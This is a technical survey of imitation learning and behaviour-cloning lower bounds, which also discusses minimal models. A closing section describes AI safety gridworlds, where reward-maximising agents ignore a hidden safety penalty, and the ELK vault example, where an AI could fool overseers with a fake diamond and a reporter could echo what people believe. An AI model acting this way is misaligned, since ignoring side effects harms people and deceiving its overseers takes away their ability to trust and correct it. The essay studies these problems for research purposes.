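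How much the expert's randomness hurts the learner depends on how much each random choice affects the total reward. The main term of the upper bound is √(σ² log |Π|/n), where σ² adds up, over all steps, the expected squared difference between the value of the expert's state and the value of the action it chooses. In the left-right example, one choice decides 100 points, so each side is 50 points from the average and σ is 50. If the expert instead chooses at random at every step between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0, then over 100 steps σ² is 100 × 0.25 and σ is 5. Doubling the horizon doubles σ in the first case but raises it only to 7.1 in the second. An expert whose random choices each have little effect on the total reward can therefore be copied with an amount of data that grows linearly with the horizon.

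### A learner that cannot copy the expert

In Ross and Bagnell's three-state MDP, behaviour cloning fails after all if the learner is misspecified. Suppose every policy in the class takes the wrong action in the first state 10% of the time, and the horizon is 100 steps. The error rate over all steps is only 0.1%, but the learner loses 9.9 points on average, and more data doesn't reduce this loss. Over 200 steps, the same 0.1% error rate can lose the learner up to 39.8 points.

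Foster and colleagues show more generally that if the best policy in the class has an error rate of ε, behaviour cloning with the error-count loss has regret of order H²(log |Π|/n + ε), and the dependence on ε is tight. For the log loss they prove a bound that is linear in H, H(log |Π|/n + ε), but there ε measures how far the best policy's distribution of whole trajectories is from the expert's. Keeping this ε small is a much stronger requirement, because a policy that errs in 0.1% of steps may make an error in 10% of trajectories.

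A similar point applies when training stops before reaching the lowest possible loss. Foster and colleagues show that, for deterministic policies, the error-count loss can match the log loss if it reaches exactly zero, and argue that falling short does less harm with the log loss. Part of that advantage comes from the units, since they average the error count over the steps but sum the log loss. A log loss that is 0.001 too high at each of 100 steps is 0.1 too high per trajectory, and the bound then allows the policy to lose about ten points, just as it does for an error rate of 0.001.

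Misspecification is common in practice. For example, small language models learn from larger ones, and robots learn from experts that see more than they do, as in Song and colleagues' experiments.

### Actions on a continuous scale

Counting errors is no longer a sensible measure when actions can take any value in a range, as steering angles and joint forces can. If the expert turns the wheel by 3.7 degrees and the learner by 3.7001, that counts as a mistake, and the learner will make one at practically every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that a learner can be within 1/n of the right action and still have an error rate of 100%. Foster and colleagues' bound is then true but useless. Since Walker2d has continuous actions, its level curve must have some other explanation.

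Rounding the actions to a finite list makes it possible to count errors again, but *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* shows that it can add a loss of order H times the rounding error. Simchowitz and colleagues show that small errors can cause far larger losses.

In their environments, the expert is deterministic and its actions change smoothly with the state. The environments are also stable, meaning that the effect of a small push dies away exponentially, with or without the expert in control. Yet for any learner that returns a smooth policy without memory, there is such an environment where the error over H steps grows at least like 1.05ᴴ times the error achievable on the expert's own states, until it reaches a ceiling. That factor is about 130 for 100 steps and 17,000 for 200. The policy may include random noise, as long as the noise is the same in every state. The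 result holds for every training method whose only data are the recordings, even if it is also given the reward.

The proof uses two environments that the recordings cannot tell apart. The state has two coordinates, x and y, and with one choice of the constants x changes as follows:

- Environment 1: next x = 1.5x + 0.75y + action
- Environment 2: next x = −0.875x + 0.75y + action

If nobody acts, the state settles to zero in both environments. In environment 1, this happens only because y responds to x and pulls it back. After the first step, the recordings contain only states with x = 0, where the expert plays −0.75y to cancel the influence of y on x. A learner that copies this action also cancels the pull that kept environment 1 stable, so it has to add its own correction, a·x.

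The expert brings x to zero in one step by using a = −1.5 in environment 1 and a = 0.875 in environment 2, but the learner doesn't know which environment it is in. Whatever a it chooses, each step multiplies x by 1.5 + a in one environment and by −0.875 + a in the other. These factors differ by 2.375, so at least one has an absolute value of at least 1.1875. At that rate, an error of 0.001 grows to 0.03 after 20 steps and to 5.4 after 50. A small initial error is unavoidable because the expert's first action follows a complicated curve that the learner can only approximate.

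The learner can avoid the failure by alternating between the two corrections, a = −1.5 and a = 0.875. One of them is right, so x is zero after two steps and never exceeds 2.4 times its original size. This policy depends on the time step, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A policy with memory can compare x before and after its first action, work out which environment it is in, and apply the right correction.

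Choosing between the two corrections at random works well. Each step has an even chance of bringing x to zero, so after ten steps the chance that any error remains is 1 in 1,024. In that rare case the error is thousands of times larger than at the start, but the average cost stays small because the cost of each step is capped. The last way to avoid the failure is to use a policy that switches between the corrections depending on the size of x, which makes the policy far from smooth near zero.

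Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that this may explain why robot engineers use diffusion policies and action chunking. A diffusion policy produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point, so its randomness can differ from state to state. With action chunking, the policy plans several actions and carries them out without looking at the state in between. In an environment based on the construction in their proof, both did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and the error of chunked policies did not grow exponentially. Ordinary cloning performed worse in use as training went on, even though its loss on held-out recordings was falling. The environment is so artificial that purely random actions beat every learned policy.

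The usual argument for chunking, as *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) describes it, is that a policy that decides less often has fewer chances to compound its errors. With chunks of eight actions, a policy makes only 13 decisions in 100 steps. Simchowitz and colleagues instead attribute the benefit to the environment's stability, which lets errors shrink while the policy isn't reacting to them. If they are right, chunking should help much less in unstable environments.

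In unstable environments with enough dimensions, error can provably grow like 2ᴴ for every learner trained only on recordings, however much memory or randomness its policy has.

Better recordings can help in cases that a cleverer policy cannot fix. Ordinary behaviour cloning avoids exponential growth in error if the expert steadies the system and its states are spread out widely enough. Random disturbances that keep knocking the expert off course can provide this spread. The recordings then show how to correct x, as Pomerleau's shifted camera images showed how to steer the van back to the middle of the road. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) analyses both remedies. It argues that some dependence on the horizon may remain in general, because a good fit to the recordings guarantees good behaviour only close to the expert's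 path.

### An expert who slips

In all of these results, the learner has to match the expert that made the recordings. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies recordings from an expert that plays the intended action with probability 1 − η and a random one with probability η. The learner has to match a clean expert that always plays the intended action. Sekhari and colleagues posed a similar problem with a hidden path through a tree, and Sriraman and colleagues extend the analysis to general classes of policies.

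For a deterministic clean expert and noise of a known kind, they bound the squared Hellinger distance between the learner and the clean expert by a constant times

(1 − η)^−(H+2) × log(|Π|/δ)/n

Without noise the first factor is 1. At 100 steps it has these values:

| Noise η | Factor (1 − η)^−(H+2) at H = 100 |
|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1.1 |
| 0.05 | 187 |
| 0.2 | 7.7 billion |

Noise well below 1/H is harmless because most recordings then contain no slips. At η = 0.05, only one recording in 169 has no slips, and at η = 0.2, only one in 4.9 billion. In the worst case, as in the tree, a recording is uninformative after its first slip. Sriraman and colleagues prove that the exponential growth is then unavoidable for any learner restricted to recordings, even one that knows exactly how the noise works.

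Interaction helps here as it did in the tree, because the learner decides where the episode goes. Sriraman and colleagues' algorithm, NAIL, keeps a weight for every policy in the class. In each round it plays a mixture of the policies according to their weights, asks the noisy expert about every state it visits, and raises the relative weight of the policies that best predicted the answers, allowing for noise. To bring the squared distance down to ε, it needs on the order of

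H² log |Π| / (ε²(1 − η)²)

rounds. Raising the noise from 0.05 to 0.2 multiplies this number by 1.41. For recordings, the same change multiplies the bound by 41 million. The H² may be more than necessary, since the best lower bound for interactive learners grows only linearly with H.

NAIL itself is impractical for a neural network, which has far too many possible policies to weigh one by one. For experiments, Sriraman and colleagues trained networks by gradient descent on a loss suggested by the theory. They compared the result with behaviour cloning and with standard on-policy distillation, in which a student language model writes text and a teacher model scores it. The main difference from standard distillation is that their student always writes its most probable token during training, whereas the standard student samples at random and so encounters more of its own errors.

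The first task was to add 31 numbers modulo 7 while writing out the intermediate steps. With a nearly perfect expert, most methods worked and behaviour cloning learned fastest. In the noisy version, the expert slipped with probability 0.2 at each token and wrote only random tokens after its first slip. Behaviour cloning and standard distillation then learned nothing, even after more than a million interactions with the expert, while both versions of the new method reached perfect accuracy. This shows the mechanism clearly, but the design nearly guarantees the result, because the expert writes 31 tokens without slipping only about once in 1,000 attempts and everything after a slip is noise. A real teacher often notices a small error or carries on sensibly after it.

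The second task used GSM-8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, with a 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model as the teacher and a 270-million-parameter one as the student. Sampling temperature controls how random a model's output is. At the normal temperature of 1, the teacher solved 59.89% of the problems. For the noisy version, Sriraman and colleagues raised the temperature to 4, and the teacher solved none. Students trained on this noisy teacher with behaviour cloning or standard distillation also solved none, but a student trained with NAIL-R, one version of the new method, learned to solve some.

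With the normal teacher, all the interactive methods did much better than behaviour cloning. Misspecification explains this gap better than noise alone, since the student is about a quarter of the teacher's size and may be unable to copy it.

The table shows how the main results depend on the horizon H and the number of trajectories n in the worst case. It leaves out constants, logarithms, and the number of states or policies.

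| Assumptions | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings only, separate rule for each step | Regret of order H²/n | Rajaraman and colleagues |
| The same, but with known transition probabilities and a deterministic expert | Regret of order H^(3/2)/n | *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* |
| Recoverable mistakes, recordings only, separate rule for each step | Regret of order H²/n | Rajaraman, Han and colleagues |
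| Recoverable mistakes, with interaction | Regret of order µH/n | Rajaraman, Han and colleagues |
| Shared parameters, realizable deterministic expert | Regret of order H/n | Foster and colleagues |
| Shared parameters, realizable expert who randomises | Regret of order H/√n | Foster and colleagues |
| Misspecified learner whose best policy has error rate ε, error-count loss | Regret of order H²(1/n + ε) | Foster and colleagues |
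| Continuous actions, stable environment, smooth policy without memory | Error at least 1.05ᴴ times the error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| Continuous actions, unstable environment, any policy | Error at least 2ᴴ times the error on the expert's states, up to a ceiling | Simchowitz and colleagues |
| Expert with noise η, recordings only | Trajectories needed grow like (1 − η)^−H | Sriraman and colleagues |
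| Expert with noise η, with interaction | At most order H²/(1 − η)² rounds needed | Sriraman and colleagues |

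## Why a failure in a simpler setting proves more

An easy setting is usually an advantage for a lower bound, although an engineer may want to discount the result because of it. Many of the lower bounds in the table above come from tiny environments where the expert never makes a mistake or the learner has more information than it would in practice.

### The worst case over a larger class

Let A and B be two classes of environments, with every environment in A also in B. Take any learner and write R(M) for its regret in environment M. Then

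max of R(M) over B ≥ max of R(M) over A

because the maximum over B already takes in every environment in A. The inequality also holds if each class gets the learner that suits it best. One can use the best learner for B on A, where its worst regret is no higher than on B, and the best learner for A does at least as well there. A lower bound for A is therefore a lower bound for B too.

A deterministic expert is a special case of an expert who randomises, with every probability equal to 0 or 1. In the quiz with 1,000 trajectories and 100 steps, the expert is deterministic, and every learner loses at least 8.7 points for some answer key. So no learner is guaranteed to lose less than that for experts in general. But a lower bound for experts who randomise may not hold for deterministic ones. For example, the lower bound of order H/√n is false for deterministic experts under shared parameters.

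A guarantee for a class of Markov decision processes also holds for every smaller class within it, so a proof that a method works is stronger when it covers a larger class. A counter-example is stronger when it comes from a smaller class, because it also rules out a guarantee for every larger class that contains it.

The inequality is only about worst cases. A car that slides off a dry, straight road is not safe in all conditions, but it might do well on snow if its winter tyres caused the slide. The inequality does not establish whether failure on easy tasks predicts failure on hard ones, which is an empirical question.

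### What "even if" adds

Theorists often use the words "even if" to mark this kind of strength. Each such clause either restricts the environments a counter-example can use or gives the learner an extra advantage.

A failure proves more when the expert is deterministic. The learner then needs to see a state only once to know the right action there, so noisy demonstrations can't explain the failure. The expert in the quiz is deterministic.

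The clause "even if the learner knows the transition probabilities" makes the theorem apply to more learners, because a learner can always ignore what it knows. The quiz counter-example doesn't work for learners that know these probabilities, and the lower bound that Rajaraman and colleagues proved for them is smaller by a factor of H.

If a learner fails even when there are only two possible experts, the richness of the policy class cannot be the problem, because the learner has only one yes-or-no fact to find out. This restriction also limits how large a failure the example can show, since two deterministic experts can never force a regret above order H/n.

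For learners restricted to recordings, requiring mistakes to be recoverable does not weaken the lower bound by more than a constant factor. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues obtained |S|H²/n with a recoverability of 1, so for those learners their theorem implies the original one, up to constants.

Foster and colleagues' two-state bound is only H/n, but it attracts so much interest because it satisfies all four clauses and holds even when the learner can query the expert.

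Conditions on the learner, by contrast, weaken a lower bound. Simchowitz and colleagues' exponential bound for stable environments is weaker because it covers only smooth policies without memory, but stronger because it holds even when the environment is stable and the expert is smooth and deterministic. Separating conditions on the environment from conditions on the learner helps a reader judge how strong a lower bound is.

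### Few states and mild assumptions

A small MDP is not necessarily simple in the sense that matters here. The car on the narrow road needs only two states, road and ditch, but one wrong action loses all the remaining reward. The example therefore lies outside the class of MDPs with recoverable mistakes and can't refute any claim about that class.

| Environment, H = 100 | States | Possible experts | Most that one mistake can cost |
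|---|---|---|---|
| Car on the narrow road | 2 | 1 | 100 |
| Quiz with a dead end | 12 | 2¹¹⁰⁰ | 100 |
| Quiz with a waiting room | 12 | more than 1,000¹¹⁰⁰ | 2 |
| Foster and colleagues' two-state MDP | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The quiz with a waiting room is the environment to cite against the claim that quadratic growth only happens when mistakes are fatal. It looks like the most complicated environment in the table, with 1,000 possible answers to every question, but the far simpler narrow road has no bearing on that claim.

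### Putting a small MDP inside a large one

Realistic tasks have more than two states, so a lower bound proved on a two-state MDP does not apply to them directly. To carry the bound over, one has to embed the small MDP, that is, find or build a part of the larger task that behaves the same way.

The easiest embedding adds unreachable states. This turns a two-state MDP into one with a million states and changes nothing else. It does not work if the class requires every state to be reachable, or requires that random disturbances can push the agent to any state.

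In a less artificial embedding, some episodes of the larger task enter the small MDP and stay there. To show that the lower bound survives, suppose that some learner did well in the larger task. One could then use it in the small MDP as follows:

1. Take the recordings from the small MDP.
2. Invent recordings for the rest of the larger task and mix them in.
3. Train the learner on the mixture and let it play in the small MDP.

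This would beat the lower bound for the small MDP, so no such learner can exist. The argument fails if step 2 requires knowing the fact hidden in the small MDP, such as which road at the fork gives the reward. That happens when the larger task reveals the fact somewhere else, for instance on a road sign ten steps earlier, or when the expert follows the same rule at every fork and some of the forks are common.

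An embedding must therefore keep the hidden fact hidden. The larger task also cannot add an action that lets the agent escape, such as a reverse gear at the edge of the ditch, or an observation that removes the difficulty, such as letters on the doors of the A and B rooms.

How much of the loss remains depends on how often episodes enter the small MDP. Suppose that one in ten does, and that the small MDP is the fork. Of 1,000 recordings, about 100 enter it. An opponent who adjusts the fork to 100 recordings can make every learner lose at least 0.18 points in those episodes, which is 0.018 per episode overall. That is exactly the bound for 1,000 recordings when the fork is the whole task. In general, if the share of episodes is w, a bound of order H/n becomes

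w × H/(wn) = H/n

and the dilution cancels out. It does not cancel for a bound of order H/√n, which shrinks by a factor of √w. It also does not cancel for a failure that persists with unlimited data. A cloner that repeats its first press in the two-button game loses 50 points on average, but if only 1% of episodes contain such a game, it loses half a point per episode. A permanent failure can be a negligible one.

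A counter-example to a specific algorithm is harder to embed in a larger task than a lower bound that holds for every learner. Li and Zhang's cloner picks actions at random in unfamiliar states, but a neural network trained on the rest of a large task will pick them in a way that depends on that other data. Its choices may be better or worse than random, and embedding the counter-example requires working out which.

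### Fewer explanations to choose from

Simple settings also make the cause of a failure easier to find. When a robot trained by behavioural cloning drops a cup, the cause may be too few demonstrations, too small a network, a poor camera or an optimiser that stopped too early. None of these can explain the failure in the two-button game, which allows unlimited recordings, every possible rule and exact minimisation of the loss. The only remaining explanation is that no recording contains a failed press.

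Simple settings are also easy to check. Ross and Bagnell's three-state MDP has only eight deterministic policies if the policy is the same at every step, so a reader can go through them all by hand and easily confirm Rajaraman and colleagues' observation that behaviour cloning succeeds there. An error in interpreting results from a physics simulator could go unnoticed for much longer.

A failure in a simple setting might still mean only that nobody could have done better. This is true at the fork, where every learner loses something because of the data. To blame a particular algorithm, one needs a control, which is another method that succeeds on the same instance, as DAgger does in the two-button game.

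Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2025), in *Theoretical Barriers in Bellman-Based Reinforcement Learning*, provide a control case with a proof. They study reinforcement learning rather than imitation, but the logic is the same. The task is the satisfiability problem (SAT), which is to find true-or-false values for a list of variables that satisfy a list of conditions, such as "x₁ or not x₃". The learner sets one variable at a time and finds out at the end whether the assignment satisfies all the conditions.

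The algorithm starts with a set of candidate value functions, each of which maps a partial assignment to 1 if a solution still seems possible and to 0 if not. It uses these candidates to guide its attempts. After a failed attempt, it discards every candidate that violates the Bellman equation at a visited state. In this task, the equation requires a state's value to equal the larger of its two successors' values.

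We can join K separate puzzles, each with only one workable value for its first variable, into one large puzzle in which those K variables come first. The algorithm then has to make K hard decisions in a row, and a failure doesn't reveal which of them was wrong, as with a lock that opens only when all K switches are set correctly. Pinon and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs at least 2ᴷ⁻¹ attempts on average, or 524,288 for 20 puzzles.

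The control is a simple version of an ordinary SAT solver. It sets the variables in the same order, and when two conditions force a variable to be both true and false, it combines them into a new condition that helps it avoid the same conflict later. It needs no more failed attempts on the joined puzzle than on all the separate puzzles together. If each of the 20 puzzles takes ten failed attempts, the joined puzzle takes at most 200.

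The theorem also holds under conditions that favor the algorithm. Earlier counter-examples of this type hid the crucial information in unknown transition probabilities, but here the algorithm knows exactly what each action does. In a related paper, *Counterexamples to RL approaches blending search and learning for problem-solving*, Pinon, Delvenne and Jungers even give the algorithm the true value of every state it visits from the Kth decision on, and it still needs 2ᴷ⁻¹ attempts. Adding hindsight experience replay, in which the learner also studies how to reach states other than the goal, doesn't help either. In this task it is obvious which partial assignments lead to which others, so the learner gains no new information.

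The comparison is not quite even, because the solver works directly with the conditions that clashed, while the value learner receives only a signal that the attempt failed. The failure therefore comes from learning from so little feedback, and a Bellman-based method with richer feedback might avoid it.

The proof also assumes that the initial candidates are no more likely to pick the right value for each first variable than the wrong one. If they had a 90% chance of picking the right value each time, an attempt would get all 20 right about one time in eight. Pinon and colleagues believe their result reflects a wider weakness, including in systems like AlphaZero, the board-game program, but the theorem covers only their idealised algorithms.

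### The path-star task

Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) looked for the same kind of evidence by experiment in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. Their path-star graph has a central node with several arms, each a chain of nodes. A language model reads a shuffled list of all the connections, followed by the central node and a goal node at the end of one arm. It then has to write out the path from the centre to the goal.

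This is behaviour cloning with the log loss, like other next-token training. The expert always writes the correct path, and during training the model sees the correct earlier nodes at every step.

Only the first step is hard, because the model has to pick the right arm. After that, it can find each node by looking up a single connection from the previous one. Working backwards from the goal has no hard step, because only one path leads from there to the centre.

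Bachmann and Nagarajan trained models on 200,000 graphs and tested them on new graphs of the same shape. The table gives the percentage of correct paths for GPT-2 Large, a language model already trained on ordinary text. Lengths include the central node.

| Graph | Standard training | Path written backwards | Earlier nodes hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms, length 5 | 48.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| 2 arms, length 20 | 49.2 | 99.9 | 0.0 |
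| 5 arms, length 5 | 19.4 | 99.6 | 99.0 |
| 10 arms, length 5 | 10.3 | 99.8 | 97.8 |
| 20 arms, length 5 | 3.5 | 99.9 | 0.0 |

With standard training, the model does no better than picking an arm at random. The design rules out many common explanations for this failure. The test graphs came from the same distribution as the training graphs, and the models fitted the training data on all but the 20-arm graphs. A small transformer trained from scratch and a recurrent model called Mamba failed in the same way, and training the models that needed less compute for up to 500 passes through the data did not help.

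Compounding error is not the cause either. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied the first node, the small transformer completed even paths of length 40 almost perfectly. The mistake happens in a state that the expert visits in every episode, so DAgger's extra labels for unfamiliar states would not fix it.

Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute the failure to a shortcut. During training, the model always sees the previous node, so it can predict every node but the first by looking up one connection, and it never has to work back from the goal. They call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. To test for it, they started the models on an arm chosen at random. On all but the 20-arm graphs, the models followed that arm to its end at least 95% of the time, whether or not it led to the goal.

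Only the first node is then left to teach the model how to trace an arm, and that is not enough. If each of four lookups could work in ten different ways, there would be 10,000 combinations, and only one of them would reliably get the first node right. Bachmann and Nagarajan also trained GPT-2 Large to predict only the first node, and it still guessed. So the first node is hard to learn even without the shortcut. The shortcut does harm because it keeps the model from using the other nodes to learn the task in steps.

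Writing the path backwards is a control that shows the network is large enough and its optimiser can find a solution. But it also changes the expert's actions, so it is not the same imitation problem. Hiding the earlier nodes during training is closer to Pinon and colleagues' control, because the model has to produce the original path. That worked in only five of the 18 combinations of model and graph, and never for Mamba. The experiment does not show whether any method could have learned the original path on the longest and widest graphs.

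Later papers filled in much of that gap by changing what the model learns to predict:

- *The Belief State Transformer* (2024) also trains the model to predict the token before a given piece of text, and it solves the task.
- *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) adds a prediction of the model's own next internal state and reports close to 100% success on every shape of graph it tried.
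- Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, prove for a simplified two-layer transformer that predicting several tokens at once leads it to attend to the goal first and then trace the path backwards.

In *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) solved small versions of the task while still using next-token prediction. This complicates the conclusion, suggested by all three results, that next-token prediction is at fault. At first, small transformers could not learn graphs of just nine nodes, even with 100 million freshly generated examples. Any one of several modest changes then made the task learnable: hiding some of the earlier nodes, choosing the goal from anywhere along the arm, mixing arms of different lengths, or training on branching trees and testing on path-stars.

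Frydenlund argues that these changes all create easier versions of the problem. If the goal is sometimes next to the first node, the model can learn a single lookup, then two in a row, then three, and so on. For four lookups with ten possibilities each, that means trying about 40 possibilities instead of 10,000. The original task has no such intermediate steps, because every arm has the same length and the goal is always at the end. Frydenlund concludes that the task is hard because it is so minimal.

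Simplifying a task can therefore remove several explanations for a failure but add a new one. Here the new explanation is that the model had no easier cases to learn from, whereas a richer task would probably include some. The nested-class argument does not rule this out, because it applies only when the learner and its data are fixed. A model trained on many kinds of graph has different data from one trained only on path-stars, and it may do better on path-stars.

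*The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) describes the path-star task as a counter-example to the idea that next-token prediction is enough to learn anything. The task is still a counter-example if that claim covers every training set. Frydenlund's results greatly weaken Bachmann and Nagarajan's conjecture that the same failure affects story-writing and other complex tasks. However, none of the changes Frydenlund tested worked well as the graphs grew. Choosing the goal from anywhere on the arm succeeded in only three of 20 runs under the original conditions, which included a fixed set of training graphs.

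### Can a model teach anything if it resembles nothing?

Philosophers of science disagree about whether we can learn anything about the real world from small artificial ones. Grüne-Yanoff, in *Appraising Models Nonrepresentationally*, argues that we can, even if nobody has shown that the model resembles a real system. On this view, people learn from a model when it justifies a change in their confidence in some hypothesis about the world. A minimal model can do this by undermining a claim that something is necessary or impossible.

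Grüne-Yanoff's main example is the economist Thomas Schelling's checkerboard. Two kinds of token start at random positions on the board, and a token moves if more than half of its neighbours are of the other kind. The tokens soon separate into clusters, so in the model a wish not to be in the minority is enough to produce segregation. Although the board does not represent any actual city, this result gave many people a reason to doubt their belief that segregation in cities required racist preferences.

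Fumagalli (2016), in *Why We Cannot Learn from Minimal Models*, objects that this account doesn't explain which features of a model let us learn from it. The definition of a minimal model is also a problem. If it means a model with no similarity at all to its target, there may be no such models, since we can nearly always find some similarity. If it means only that nobody has established a similarity, the thesis becomes trivial. In *Minimal Models, Minimal Results*, Fumagalli later extended the criticism to claims about what could really happen, as opposed to what our knowledge doesn't rule out. Fumagalli accepts that highly idealised models can support such claims if they have some link to the world.

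The two-button game is a good test of both positions, because one can use it against quite different claims.

The two-button game refutes the claim that behaviour cloning matches a perfect expert in every environment if it has enough recordings. Unlike a checkerboard that stands in for a city, the game is itself one of the things the claim is about, so it doesn't have to resemble anything else. Fumagalli's objection therefore doesn't apply to this refutation, or to most of the theorems in the previous sections, which are of the same type.

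Suppose an engineer believes that a cloned robot can get stuck repeating a failed action only if it had too few recordings. This is a claim of necessity about real machines, much like the one about racist preferences. The game shows that the same symptom can also arise when the expert knows something the robot cannot see. Grüne-Yanoff would say that the engineer has learned something, unless something else they know rules out that cause.

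But if the game produced the symptom only with a loss function that nobody uses, the engineer would have little reason to change their mind. The actual game is convincing because real robots do learn by imitating experts who see more than they do, as in Song and colleagues' experiments. Fumagalli is right that the argument depends on this similarity. Grüne-Yanoff's account is close to this position, since it relies on background knowledge and Schelling connected the checkerboard to the real world in one respect, the wish not to be in the minority.

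If the engineer then claims that this particular robot is stuck because its expert saw more than it does, the game is not evidence for that claim by either philosopher's standard. To test the claim, the engineer would have to give the robot the missing information, or add recordings in which the expert fails and recovers, and see whether the repetition stops.

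## From a small example to realistic tasks: when the inference holds

Hardly anyone studies the two-button game for its own sake. People who cite it usually mean that a cloned robot will also get stuck in a kitchen. Written out, their argument goes like this:

1. The method fails in a simple MDP.
2. Realistic tasks contain the same difficulty.
3. Nothing else in those tasks compensates for it.
4. Therefore the method will fail in realistic tasks.

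A proof can establish the failure in the simple MDP, but we have to study kitchens to find out whether they contain the same difficulty and whether something else in them compensates for it. The nested-class argument doesn't settle either question, because it concerns only worst cases.

### Gridworlds, diamonds and a vault

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) makes this argument explicitly. It presents a set of environments on grids of at most 10 by 10 cells, each isolating one safety problem. The paper suggests using them as "minimal safety checks", because an algorithm that misbehaves there is "also unlikely to behave safely in real-world, safety-critical environments".

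In one of these environments, a box stands between the agent and its goal. The agent can push the box down into a corner, where it gets stuck permanently, or take a slightly longer route that pushes it sideways. The reward depends only on how quickly the agent reaches the goal, but a hidden performance score also deducts 10 points for a box stuck in a corner. According to *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the short route earns a reward of 45 and a performance score of 35, while the detour earns 43 on both. A learner that maximises reward therefore takes the short route. Both of the reinforcement-learning programs that Leike and colleagues trained, A2C and Rainbow, learned to ignore what happened to the box.

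Leike and colleagues expected this, since neither program can take the hidden score into account. The result matters for real systems only if their designers also leave important things out of the reward. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* moves closer to such systems by pairing five gridworlds with written scenarios, such as a database migration, that raise the same safety concern. But the researchers deliberately put the concern into each scenario, so the pairs can't show how often it comes up in ordinary database work.

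In *MIRI's Approach*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Soares chooses research problems by looking for those that would remain unsolved in a much easier version of the task. For example, Soares argues that nobody knows how to write a program that makes as much diamond as possible, even with a computer the size of Jupiter, so a shortage of computing power can't be the only obstacle. The two-button game rules out a shortage of recordings as the only obstacle in the same way.

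However, engineers sometimes manage without the missing idea. Soares accepts that neural-network researchers could probably have got quite far without a formal theory of probability, but argues that they would have had more trouble designing highly reliable systems.

In *My research methodology*, Christiano considers ways to stop AI systems from deceiving people and resisting correction. If a technique fails on a system that reasons simply, Christiano doubts that it will work on one that reasons in complicated ways, because no technique proposed so far relies on complexity. A bigger, messier model is more likely to have some part with a given desirable property, but less likely to have it in every part.

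*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) applies this approach to an imaginary vault that contains a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible series of actions and picks a series whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake. To catch this, the designers train a second program, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases where people know the answer.

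Two kinds of reporter fit all the training answers. One reports the information in the predictor, and the other reports what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the video fools people, just as the rules "repeat the last press" and "switch after a failure" differ only after a failed press.

To keep the example simple, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor uses a Bayes net, a diagram of variables and the probabilistic links between them. They admit that a real predictor would be messier, though they think it would probably use something similar among other methods. They defend the assumption mainly by arguing that such a predictor is logically consistent and physically possible, so "our training strategy is not allowed to fail".

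This is a requirement rather than a prediction, and it applies whether or not real predictors work this way. The Alignment Research Center, which published the work on the vault, concedes in its announcement *Prizes for ELK proposals* that such situations "may or may not come up in practice". An engineer who wants to know what a particular robot will do needs a prediction, and predictions from small examples have a mixed record.

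### Divergence in two states and in 57 games

A well-known family of counter-examples in reinforcement learning concerns programs that estimate the value of each state, meaning the future reward they expect from it. These estimates can grow without limit when a program does three things at once:

- It uses the same parameters to estimate the values of many states (function approximation).
- It adjusts each estimate towards its estimate for the next state (bootstrapping).
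- It learns from a different mix of states than the policy it is evaluating would visit (off-policy learning).

Researchers call this combination the deadly triad. Baird published a counter-example in 1995, and Tsitsiklis and Van Roy published a smaller one in 1997. *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses the smaller one to explain the problem.

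There are two states, and the learner adjusts a single number, w. Its estimate is w for the first state and 2w for the second. The first state leads to the second and all rewards are zero, so the correct value of w is 0. If the learner updates only the first state, it moves w towards the discounted estimate for the second state, 2γw, where γ is the weight given to rewards one step later. The change at each update is

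step size × (2γ − 1) × w

If γ is above 1/2, w moves away from zero. Raising the first estimate also raises the second, which is the target for the next update. With γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.1, w grows to about 11,500 times its original size in 100 updates.

Deep Q-networks (DQN) combine all three ingredients, yet they learned to play many Atari games. To find out why, van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN variants on 57 Atari games with 336 combinations of settings, three times each, for a total of 57,456 runs. They limited each reward to between −1 and 1 and used a discount of 0.99, so no true value could exceed 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, and any estimate above that had to be wrong.

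The estimates did not grow without limit in any run, but in 61% of the runs with ordinary Q-learning they exceeded 100 at some point, which is impossible for the true values. Estimates often rose above a million and then usually came back down. Runs with impossible estimates tended to score worse in the games.

The table shows how three changes affected the share of ordinary Q-learning runs with impossible estimates.

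| Change | Before | After | What the researchers expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up rewards over 10 steps instead of 1 before using an estimate | 94% | 21% | A decrease |
| Train much more often on steps with large prediction errors | 52% | 77% | An increase |
| Use a larger network | 53% | 67% | A decrease |

The theory behind the two-state example therefore helped find the causes of trouble, although it suggested the wrong effect for network size. The example itself was a poor guide to how bad the trouble would get.

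The two-state example was also a poor guide to how well one of the remedies, the target network, works in practice. A target network is a copy of the learner's network that is updated only occasionally and supplies the estimates for the next state. In the two-state example, it only slows the divergence. Between one copy and the next, w moves towards 2 × 0.99 = 1.98 times the copied value, and the next copy starts from there. But in the Atari games, the two update rules that relied on target networks for their estimates were the most stable of the four tested.

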